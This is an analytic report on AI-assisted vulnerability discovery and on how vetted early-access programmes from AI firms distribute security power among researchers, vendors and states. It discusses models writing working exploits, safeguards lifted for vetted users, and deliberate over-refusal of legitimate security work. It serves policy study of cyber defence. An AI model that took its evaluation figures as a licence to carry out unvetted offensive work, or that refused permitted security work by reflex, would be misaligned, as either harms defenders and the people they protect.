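# How AI-assisted vulnerability discovery shifts security power between individual researchers, companies and states

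## How software flaws are found, reported and fixed

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit, such as hand over private files or give a stranger control of the machine. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Large programs contain many unnoticed flaws, and until recently a serious one could take a skilled person weeks to find. AI models now do much of this work overnight. The AI company Anthropic announced an unusually strong model in April 2026 and offered it first to organisations it had picked. Software security specialists disagree about whether this benefits independent researchers, the companies that make AI models and widely used software, or governments. Much of the disagreement is about what happens to a flaw between the day someone finds it and the day the last user installs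 the repair.

### The life of one flaw

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation that mediates between people who find flaws and those who must fix them, divides the process of handling a flaw into phases. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists them as discovery, reporting, validation, repair, public announcement and, finally, deployment of the fix on the machines that need it. Real cases do not always follow this order.

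Log4j is a free component that programs use to record their own activity. A project under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, maintains it. In 2013 the project accepted a feature from an outside contributor, which had a flaw that could give an attacker broad control of a system. Developers elsewhere built Log4j into thousands of other packages. *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, describes what followed.

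On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, in China, reported the flaw to Apache. The engineer was an outside researcher, a person or team that searches for flaws in software made by someone else. Apache was the vendor, the company or project that makes the software and can fix it. A finder can instead publish the flaw at once, keep it, sell it, or use it to break into systems. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after a fix or a set period, often 90 days. The deadline gives the finder some leverage, because the details will become public even if the vendor ignores the report. A finder who gets no answer can also go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which checks the report and brings in the vendor, or several vendors when many products contain the same code.

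The vendor then has to confirm the problem and decide how urgent it is. It can give the report a low priority or deny that the behaviour is a vulnerability.

The vulnerability then gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public entry with a standard number that identifies one disclosed vulnerability; the Log4j flaw is CVE-2021-44228. Many vendors are authorised to issue numbers for their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the issuer closest to the product, often the vendor, has a right of first refusal. If a flaw is already public and that issuer declines or does not respond within 72 hours, an overseeing body must judge the case and, if the flaw is real, direct another issuer to number it. A finder whose flaw is still secret is in a weaker position, because a vendor's denial sends the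 finder into a dispute procedure. If a vendor that issues no numbers of its own will not request one or cannot be reached, MITRE, an American non-profit that acts as an issuer of last resort, takes valid requests directly from the finder. A vendor can therefore delay a record, but a persistent finder can usually get one without the vendor's help. The CVE rules set no disclosure deadline, so custom and bargaining determine how long a flaw stays secret, except where national law intervenes.

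Only the vendor can release the official fix. Apache was still working on one when another party made the flaw public, so it had to try to finish before attackers exploited the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists yet, and a zero-day attack uses one before it is publicly disclosed.

In a smoother case, the vendor publishes the fix, a security advisory and the CVE record at about the same time. Attackers read them too, and *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes the fix itself as a roadmap to the flaw. Attackers can use it against anyone who has not yet installed the fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its installation on users' machines.

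For Log4j that gap has been very long. Nearly every organisation with a network had to install the fix, and no list existed of the products that contained the component. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to survive for "perhaps a decade or longer". It also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though it conceded that nobody keeps an authoritative count. The board worried that mandatory reporting rules in China, the finder's home state, might show the Chinese government serious flaws before vendors had patched them.

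### Who did the searching before 2026

Outside researchers did most of the visible work. Many earn part of their living from bug bounties, programmes in which vendors pay them for each valid report, and a vendor's advisory usually credits them by name. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) counts about 7,200 outside people and teams with at least one credit in 2024. Most find very few flaws. The 18,650 researchers credited between January 2024 and March 2026, including vendors' own staff, averaged 0.15 flaws a month, and a few prolific researchers found far more than the rest.

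Vendors also employ teams to search their own code. Some go further: Google's Project Zero and Cisco's Talos publish flaws in other companies' products.

Fewer than half of CVE records include a finder's name, so Mosk added vendors' acknowledgement pages, bounty programmes' lists and programmers' notes on code changes. Together, these sources identify a finder for 73.0% of the 176,384 CVEs published from January 2024 to October 2026. The table shows the results, with separate figures for the products of the Glasswing firms. These firms are IBM and the twelve launch partners of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself. All of them had early access to the model Claude Mythos Preview.

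| Who found the flaw | All CVEs, January 2024 to October 2026 | Glasswing firms' products, before April 2026 | Other non-Chinese firms' products, before April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 52.6% | 34.4% | 56.1% |
| Other organisations or projects | 16.5% | 27.2% | 16.8% |
| Vendors' own teams (explicit evidence only) | 4.0% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| Unknown | 27.0% | 25.1% | 25.6% |

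The 4.0% share for vendors is too low, because Mosk counts a flaw as the vendor's own find only if a credited finder works there or the vendor states that it found the flaw internally. The vendors' share rises to 14.7%, and the unknown share falls to 16.3%, if vendors are also credited with flaws that their advisories list without thanking anyone and with Linux kernel fixes that name no reporter. Even this probably leaves out many flaws, because a flaw that a vendor finds and fixes before release normally gets no CVE.

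The figure for individuals also needs some care, because it includes anyone whose credit gives no employer. A third of the CVEs outside the Glasswing and Chinese firms come from three issuers that specialise in small web applications and add-ons for the website software WordPress, so these products weigh heavily in a count of flaws. Individuals found closer to a third of the flaws in the operating systems, browsers and network equipment that most other software depends on.

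Some finders sell flaws or keep them instead of reporting them. Brokers buy flaws and resell them to customers who don't want the vendor to know, since a fix would make the purchase worthless. Some state agencies find their own. The undisclosed flaws that a government or company keeps for its own use are called its stockpile, and outsiders normally learn of a stockpiled flaw only when someone catches it in use. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. For the first time in this series by Google's threat analysts, it attributed more of them to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, than to state espionage groups.

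Google's analysts could attribute only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, and among those, surveillance vendors led states by a thin margin. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that 18 were definitely or probably attributed to surveillance vendors. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) gives the firm attributions as 15 to surveillance vendors and 12 to states. The two groups overlap, because governments are among the spyware firms' customers. It does seem clear that a buyer with enough money no longer needed its own experts. Charrier and colleagues describe the spyware firm Intellexa as a prolific buyer and user of zero-days that sells to "high paying customers".

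### How a model searches code

An AI model looks for vulnerabilities much as a human researcher would. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Anthropic. Testers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and give the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about where it might fail, and runs the program to test the hypothesis. It repeats these steps until it either stops without finding one or writes a report with a demonstration. Many copies work at once on different files, starting with those the model has rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy reads the reports and discards the trivial ones.

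Automated searching is much older than AI-assisted discovery. Tools called fuzzers feed a program enormous numbers of random inputs to see if any break it. A model can instead work out which input would break it. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues tested the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and found serious flaws in code that fuzzers had tested for years. The model found one by reading the project's record of past fixes and looking for the same mistake elsewhere.

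AI-assisted search is cheap compared with expert labour. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had been there for 27 years. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but this understates the cost of finding it, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Someone then has to check the findings, which is harder for some kinds of flaw than others. In a memory-safety flaw, the program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, which tends to crash it or set off an automatic memory checker. The model can therefore test each finding with almost no effort and keep trying. A missing permission check produces no such signal. The program runs normally while showing one customer another's records, and only someone who knows what the designers intended can recognize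 the error. Before April 2026, by Mosk's count, memory-safety flaws made up 33.0% of the CVEs in Glasswing firms' products and 15.5% in those of other non-Chinese firms. The flaws that models check most easily were therefore about twice as large a share of CVEs at the firms that got the strongest model first.

A crash does not by itself prove that a program has a security flaw. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Opus 4.6 reported a memory flaw in the Firefox browser after twenty minutes. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw and sent it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, with a fix the model had drafted. By then, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked for everything in bulk, and the team submitted 112 reports. All 112 described real bugs, but only 22 became CVEs; the others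 were bugs with no recorded security consequence. Mozilla shipped most of the fixes in its next release, Firefox 148.

In 2025, AI-assisted vulnerability discovery was still largely confined to research projects. Google's Big Sleep agent, which had found a memory flaw in the SQLite database engine the year before, reported more flaws, and the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between automated systems that find and repair flaws in open-source code. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still put the coding tasks that agents could reliably complete at about half an hour of a programmer's time. By that month, Anthropic's team had used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 validated high-severity flaws. But an attack requires both a vulnerability and an exploit for it, as the research group Epoch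 AI points out, and Opus 4.6 turned the flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, did so 181 times when Carlini and colleagues reran the test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which describes separate trials by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports an improvement over the model's predecessors, with the clearest gains on simulated attacks of many steps.

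### Security power, and two questions about it

In this report, security power means the ability to find flaws, learn of them first, fix or use them, and decide who else may search for them. Different parties often hold these abilities. An outside researcher may know of a flaw in a commercial product weeks before anyone else but be unable to fix it. A spyware firm can use a flaw and has a strong incentive to keep it unfixed. The vendor can fix the flaw but may be the last to learn of it.

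The fourth part used to matter least, because anyone with the skill and a copy of the program could look for flaws in it, within some limits set by the law and the terms of bounty programmes. It matters more when the best tool for finding flaws is a restricted model, meaning a model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, that only vetted users may run. The model's maker then decides who can search with it. The maker of an open-weight model can't control this, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run it without permission.

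A change levels if it narrows the gap in security power between groups, and concentrates if it widens the gap. Whether it makes people safer is a separate question, but people often confuse the two when arguing about AI and security. Suppose two firms each ship software with 1,000 hidden flaws. One uses a strong model to remove 500 of them, and the other uses a weaker model to remove 100. Customers of both firms are safer than before, but one firm's software now has 400 more flaws than the other's. Now suppose that everyone, including criminals, receives the same strong model at the same time. The gap in the ability to find flaws narrows, but everyone may be worse off for as long as attackers work faster than users can install fixes.

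A count of repaired flaws can show that software is getting safer, but showing who has gained an advantage over whom requires comparing groups. Mosk concludes from the same data both that early access helped defenders fix flaws before attackers used them and that it created an asymmetry between firms in different countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares governments, separating "producer states" (in practice the United States and China) from "dependent states" (everyone else). A hospital in a dependent state may well run safer software because an American vendor searched its code with a restricted model, but the hospital's government would depend for part of its cyber defence on access that another state can withdraw within days.

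## Restricted early access and the case for it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict access to their strongest models for finding software flaws. They release some models to users they have vetted before ordinary customers. Other models are open to ordinary customers but refuse much security work, with fewer refusals for vetted users. All three companies give roughly the same reason, that the people who repair important software need time with the new tools before attackers have tools as good.

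### How the programmes grew

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the launch partners of Project Glasswing and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments in which AI companies measure use). It also donated $4 million to open-source security, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains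 Log4j.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the criterion was that a successful attack on the member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

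A week later Anthropic split its strongest model into two versions. The public got Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards passed risky requests to a weaker model, and Glasswing's members got Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Users who pass vetting therefore now get the same model with the blocks removed. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price. The thousand runs on OpenBSD that cost under $20,000 in April would cost under $6,400 today if each run used as many tokens.

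Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program, which lifted some blocks on its less capable models for security professionals who applied. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026), Anthropic added Mythos to the programme and divided it into three tiers. Glasswing's members move to the highest tier, and individuals can apply for the lowest.

OpenAI relied on identity checks from the beginning. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that its models' score on hacking-contest puzzles had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and warned that the same skills could help attackers. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, and its models refused verified users less often. It later released special models. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the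 May model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5 but not significantly more skilled. In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

On 5 November, OpenAI introduced a new model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The company trained it to find exploitable flaws and to stay within the limits a researcher sets. In *GPT-6-Cyber*, the software directory TrustList lists its price at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Mythos 5.2.

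Google came last, offering Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners in July. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published neither prices nor selection criteria. The Fairwind Program followed on 2 September. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, counted more than 650 partners, over three times as many as Glasswing had in June. He gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms.

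Google then used Fairwind for its general models too. Fairwind members were the first to receive Gemini 4 Argon, without guardrails, on 1 October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google gave vetted defenders Gemini 4 Carbon on 29 October. By 10 November it had opened the model to paying developers and businesses (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*), so the defenders had a head start of at most twelve days.

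### Who qualifies

The table sets out the current terms, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the Daybreak help page of OpenAI and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

| Tier | What it unlocks | Main checks | Open to individuals? | Excluded countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet for malware analysis, incident response and checking of reported flaws | Identity or business verification; account of the work; multi-factor login | Yes | No list; Anthropic considers local law |
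| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Exploit development and authorised simulated attacks, for up to 75 users | Also staff background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of a testing record | No | As above |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users | Also an in-depth review with the US government | No | As above |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Identity verification; for individuals, a physical security key | Yes, from age 18 | No list |
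| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Cyber; fewer refusals on the stronger Astra models; GPT-6 Cyber after a separate approval | Stronger verification and access controls | No, apart from some existing exceptions | No list |
| Google: Fairwind | Gemini models for security work and CodeMender, a tool that repairs code | Background check on the organisation; phishing-resistant login; a record of which employees use it | No; organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team | No list |

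Even without a list, Anthropic restricts who can join. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* said the company may turn down an organisation because of the law where it operates, the risk that someone will divert the model to other uses, or the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. The concern about compulsion presumably counts against firms in any country whose government can commandeer their tools, but Anthropic names no such country, so applicants there can't know in advance whether applying is worthwhile. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* adds that Anthropic can ban accounts that connect from places it does not support.

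Approval also comes with limits. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and extortion in every tier. OpenAI allows tests only on systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test. Google permits defensive work and academic research.

### The argument for a head start

Supporters of restricted early access argue that a model that is good at finding flaws is also good at exploiting them, and that filters cannot yet tell a defender's request from an attacker's. They add that other developers will soon have equally strong models and may release them without filters. Until then, they argue, the model does the most good with the people who maintain widely used software, because their repairs also protect users outside the programme. On this view, some organisations have a better tool than others only until such tools become common.

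The first of these premises became truer during 2026. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, so a company could have given defenders most of the benefit at little risk. Mythos Preview is good at both. Defenders also need some of the same help as attackers. OpenAI's May announcement includes a request for a working demonstration of a published flaw, to confirm that a fix is effective. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, since an attacker could have typed the same words, but the same model complied when a verified user asked.

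Filters can be strong without being precise. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level skills. It was able to release Fable 5 seven days later by blocking more than necessary. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might refuse some legitimate security work. Four months later, Anthropic's generally available models still blocked most cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

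OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed a set of advanced requests it had assembled, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Daybreak Red. The test measures compliance more than skill. It also provides no evidence that any filter can tell good requests from bad ones, because GPT-5.6-Cyber accepted nearly all of them and GPT-5.6 Sol almost none. OpenAI makes that distinction when it decides who may use which model.

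Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Its large rivals moved at least that fast. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level of its risk scale, in its next model. But OpenAI and Google also restrict access, so their progress does little to give criminals unfiltered tools. How soon criminals get such tools depends mainly on open-weight models, which trail the restricted ones by some months.

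If that lag is very short, defenders gain little from a head start, and if it is very long, the inequality is no longer temporary. The full cycle usually takes the 90 days of coordinated disclosure plus the patch gap. Google's twelve days with Carbon are enough for a company to scan its own code and make some urgent repairs, but not to complete the cycle unless it also works much faster than vendors traditionally have.

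I find shared benefit the most persuasive part of the case for restricted early access when the software is a browser or an operating system, and the least persuasive part when it is a small product that nobody on the access list maintains.

 

When Apple or Microsoft repairs an operating system, the fix reaches a clinic that could never have obtained Mythos. Repairs to open-source components such as Log4j spread the benefit further. A firm that sells scheduling software to a few hundred dentists gets no such help with its own code, so its flaws will still be there when attackers get a comparable model.

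Even in the big products, finding a flaw doesn't help anyone until the flaw is repaired. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced its Cyber Mission and, on the same day, launched free scans for open-source projects. In the announcement, it conceded that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. This doesn't refute the case for early access, which rests on a comparison with simultaneous release, but it does mean that a large number of discoveries is weak evidence for it.

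### Is the inequality temporary?

So far, access to any particular model has widened over time. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos-class models in April and about 200 in June, and since October freelance researchers with a passport have been able to apply. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" will need the most advanced tools. OpenAI also expects access to broaden as its verification methods improve.

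The best model keeps changing, though. Under OpenAI's current terms, Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Red organisations get fewer refusals on those two models, and only some Red organisations can use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says it is working on extending the reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users, but if a stronger model has arrived by then, they will be behind again. A series of temporary head starts can therefore keep the same organisations permanently ahead, even though each restriction ends on schedule.

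Delayed access to the best model is less of a problem for safety than for the distribution of power. A dentist's patients are better off if the previous best model checks the scheduling software, even if someone else has a newer one. But when an outside researcher competes with a vendor's own team to find flaws, the easy ones may be gone by the time the researcher can use the new model.

One way to shorten the wait is to share what a model produces without sharing the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. A customer who receives only a list of suggested repairs has much less opportunity to do harm. Since August, Anthropic has offered companies on its enterprise plan Mythos scans of their own code on these terms. OpenAI lets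 approved partners build its restricted models into security products and services. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), published in February, similarly recommends confining offensive agents to audited test environments and passing on what they learn to agents that can only defend.

This protects more people, but the companies that hold the model still choose which targets to examine and which questions to ask. Someone who wants to investigate a product against its vendor's wishes needs more than a list of repairs to their own code.

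### Identity and intent

A passport shows who someone is but little about what they plan to do. A verified employee can take a bribe or lose control of an account. Many honest researchers work under pseudonyms or live in places the companies do not serve. The checks can also be quick. A researcher writing in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked a piece of security work in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher's application that afternoon. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is too short a time to learn much about a stranger's intentions.

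The companies reply that identity is only one of their checks. OpenAI also lists account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. A thief who steals a password can't log in without the physical security key. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time, and it requires most participants to let it retain their data, normally for 30 days with Mythos, so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so behaviour can still count against a user who has passed the identity check.

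On this account, verification works more by making users traceable and giving them something to lose than by testing their character. That should deter a professional with a career and a legal name to protect, but it should do much less against a state agency that can supply a convincing front company. This may be why Anthropic asks for evidence in public registries and considers who an applicant's customers are. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the arrangement works. In its August announcement, OpenAI reports how often its models comply with advanced requests but gives no rate of misuse among approved users.

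Monitoring burdens honest users. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), describes the arrangement as closer surveillance of specialists' activities in return for models without their filters. For someone looking for unknown flaws, the retained record of those activities is valuable because, after a successful search, it may describe a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know about.

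### Whom a vetted list favours

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A firm with a government-affairs office and an existing contract has an advantage in such lobbying. The article also points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI sell their riskiest models while keeping them from the wrong people.

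Written criteria have since replaced some of the lobbying, but they reward reputation too. A security firm can qualify for Red Team Access by showing a recent CVE credit, a recognised testing accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident-response teams, or authority to issue CVE numbers. A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and supply a redacted report or a client's reference. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a famous laboratory can demonstrate more easily than a student.

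Anthropic can fairly answer that one recent CVE credit is a low bar for a firm, and that it chose Glasswing's members for the damage an attack on them would do rather than for their fame. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI states that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access. Open-source maintainers, who often have neither money nor certificates, can apply as individuals, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure their projects.

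These replies work better for small organisations than for individuals. Individuals found more than half of all recent CVEs by Mosk's count, yet they cannot apply for Anthropic's tiers that permit exploit development or for OpenAI's specialised models. OpenAI's August announcement had described both Daybreak tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. On the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, the result was 2.0% for Blue and 95.0% for Red. A lone researcher can still do a great deal with Blue or Defense Access, including sorting and confirming flaws, but may not get as far as the working exploit that would convince a reluctant vendor.

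Who should control access is still an open question. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing. For now, each company decides whom to admit, and the US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier. The government can also override a company's choices, as it did in June, when an export order suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes the letter of protest that nearly 150 security leaders signed.

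## The case that AI gives individuals what only experts and states had

Vetting users keeps a skill in trusted hands only if other people can't get it elsewhere. Several security writers think they soon will be able to, or already can. They argue that the need for expertise used to limit how many flaws people could find and exploit. Models now supply that expertise and the price of using them keeps falling, so more people and organisations can find and exploit flaws. The writers disagree sharply about whether this is good news.

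### Attention as a form of protection

Thomas Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, published in late March 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, explains why the expertise was scarce. Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, writes that people who develop browser exploits have had to learn many obscure details. For example, they had to know how font libraries are laid out in memory, because the code that draws fonts, though dull, handles data from untrusted sources. Few people would make that effort, and those who did focused on valuable, prestigious targets such as browsers and phones.

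Less valuable targets were safer because the best hackers ignored them. A flaw in a regional bank's router could earn a criminal a ransom, but a reliable way into Google's Chrome browser was worth far more. Ptacek argues that this "scarcity of elite attention" protected ordinary organisations as well as their deliberate defences did, and that IT departments everywhere built it into their estimates of risk. AI agents remove this protection because they can target everything. Chrome will probably cope, since it has expert staff and updates itself, but some of the neglected equipment can only be updated by someone who travels to the site.

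Karpf, who served at US Cyber Command and now evaluates security companies, describes the same scarcity from the government's side in *The Monks and the Machine*. Karpf recalls that the expertise took the United States decades and billions of dollars to build, and that only a few hundred people with security clearances had it. This is an insider's impression, and it fits only the hardest work, since thousands of outside researchers were already earning credit for finding ordinary flaws.

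### Can a model replace the expert?

Ptacek thinks language models are unusually well suited to vulnerability research. In training, a model has already absorbed vast amounts of source code and the published descriptions of every known type of flaw. The search consists largely of spotting a familiar kind of mistake and working out whether an attacker could reach it, and a simple trial shows whether an exploit works. Researchers had been spending about a fifth of their time on computer science and the rest on what Ptacek compares to jigsaw puzzles, and he says that "now everybody has a universal jigsaw solver."

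Ptacek and Karpf both rely on the work of Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. At a security conference in early 2026, Carlini described using Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, to search the kernel of the Linux operating system for flaws. It found several that an attacker could exploit over a network, including one that had been there for 23 years. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes Carlini on flaws of this type: "I have never found one of these in my life before." Models released a few months earlier found a small fraction as many. Karpf describes a second demonstration, on the publishing software Ghost, in which the model took minutes to find a flaw that gave strangers access to the administrators' database.

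But Carlini is an expert who works for the model's maker. He also had several hundred Linux crashes that he hadn't reported, because he hadn't had time to check that they were real. The demonstrations are therefore better evidence that AI lets one expert do the work of many than that it lets beginners match experts.

Better evidence about beginners comes from two studies at the research organisation RAND. In the first, novices and technically trained people had up to eight hours to solve hacking puzzles with the help of chatbots from August 2025. They almost never solved the harder ones, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same puzzles to Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.6 and a cheaper model. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less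 than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge. The second study did not test novices, so its conclusion about them is an inference, though a reasonable one given such simple prompts. The puzzles also had no defenders trying to detect and stop the attack.

Two cases involve newcomers. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Those engineers had access to a restricted model and presumably knew a lot about software. Otto (2026), a journalist with no coding experience, had neither advantage. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* describes how Otto used two free models and took six hours to find a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. Otto's success shows that a beginner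 no longer needs money or anyone's approval to find a serious flaw in a minor product, though one case isn't enough to show how often other beginners would fail.

The levelling view also has a historical precedent. Reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates without its source code, was slow manual work until tools such as IDA Pro put it within many people's reach. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (October 2025), Adkins, Evron and Schneier suggest that AI-assisted discovery could spread in the same way and turn rare expertise into a commodity. They called their forecasts speculation and expected the most skilled people to keep an edge for a time. The comparison fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because IDA Pro runs on its owner's computer and its maker has no say in what the owner examines, while a company that hosts a model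 can refuse a request or close an account.

Ptacek put the forecast to veteran researchers, and none disputed its direction. One, who works for a large vendor, expected layers of defence to keep exploits difficult even after flaws became easy to find. That expectation looked wrong within weeks, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had written a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped the protections of both the browser and the operating system. However, Anthropic first gave access to people it had chosen. Another researcher pointed out that many techniques are unpublished and wondered whether a model could reinvent them. Ptacek accepts that this may leave work for the very best humans, but recalls that the discoveries with the most impact were usually the boring ones.

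### What an attempt costs

Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put the cost of a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company at about £65. Over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though no public model completed all of it. The NCSC added that the models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

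Models soon completed full runs. In July, AISI and its American counterpart published results for a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to cross. With safeguards off, the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 succeeded in one. An attacker has to pay for failed attempts too, so the expected cost of a success is the price of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt still cost £65, a success would cost about £650 at one in ten and about £110 at six in ten. An individual could afford either sum, though prices differ between models and the simulated network had weak defences.

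The skill available for a given price is also rising quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a later estimate of about half that time, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI found that both models succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure their abilities properly.

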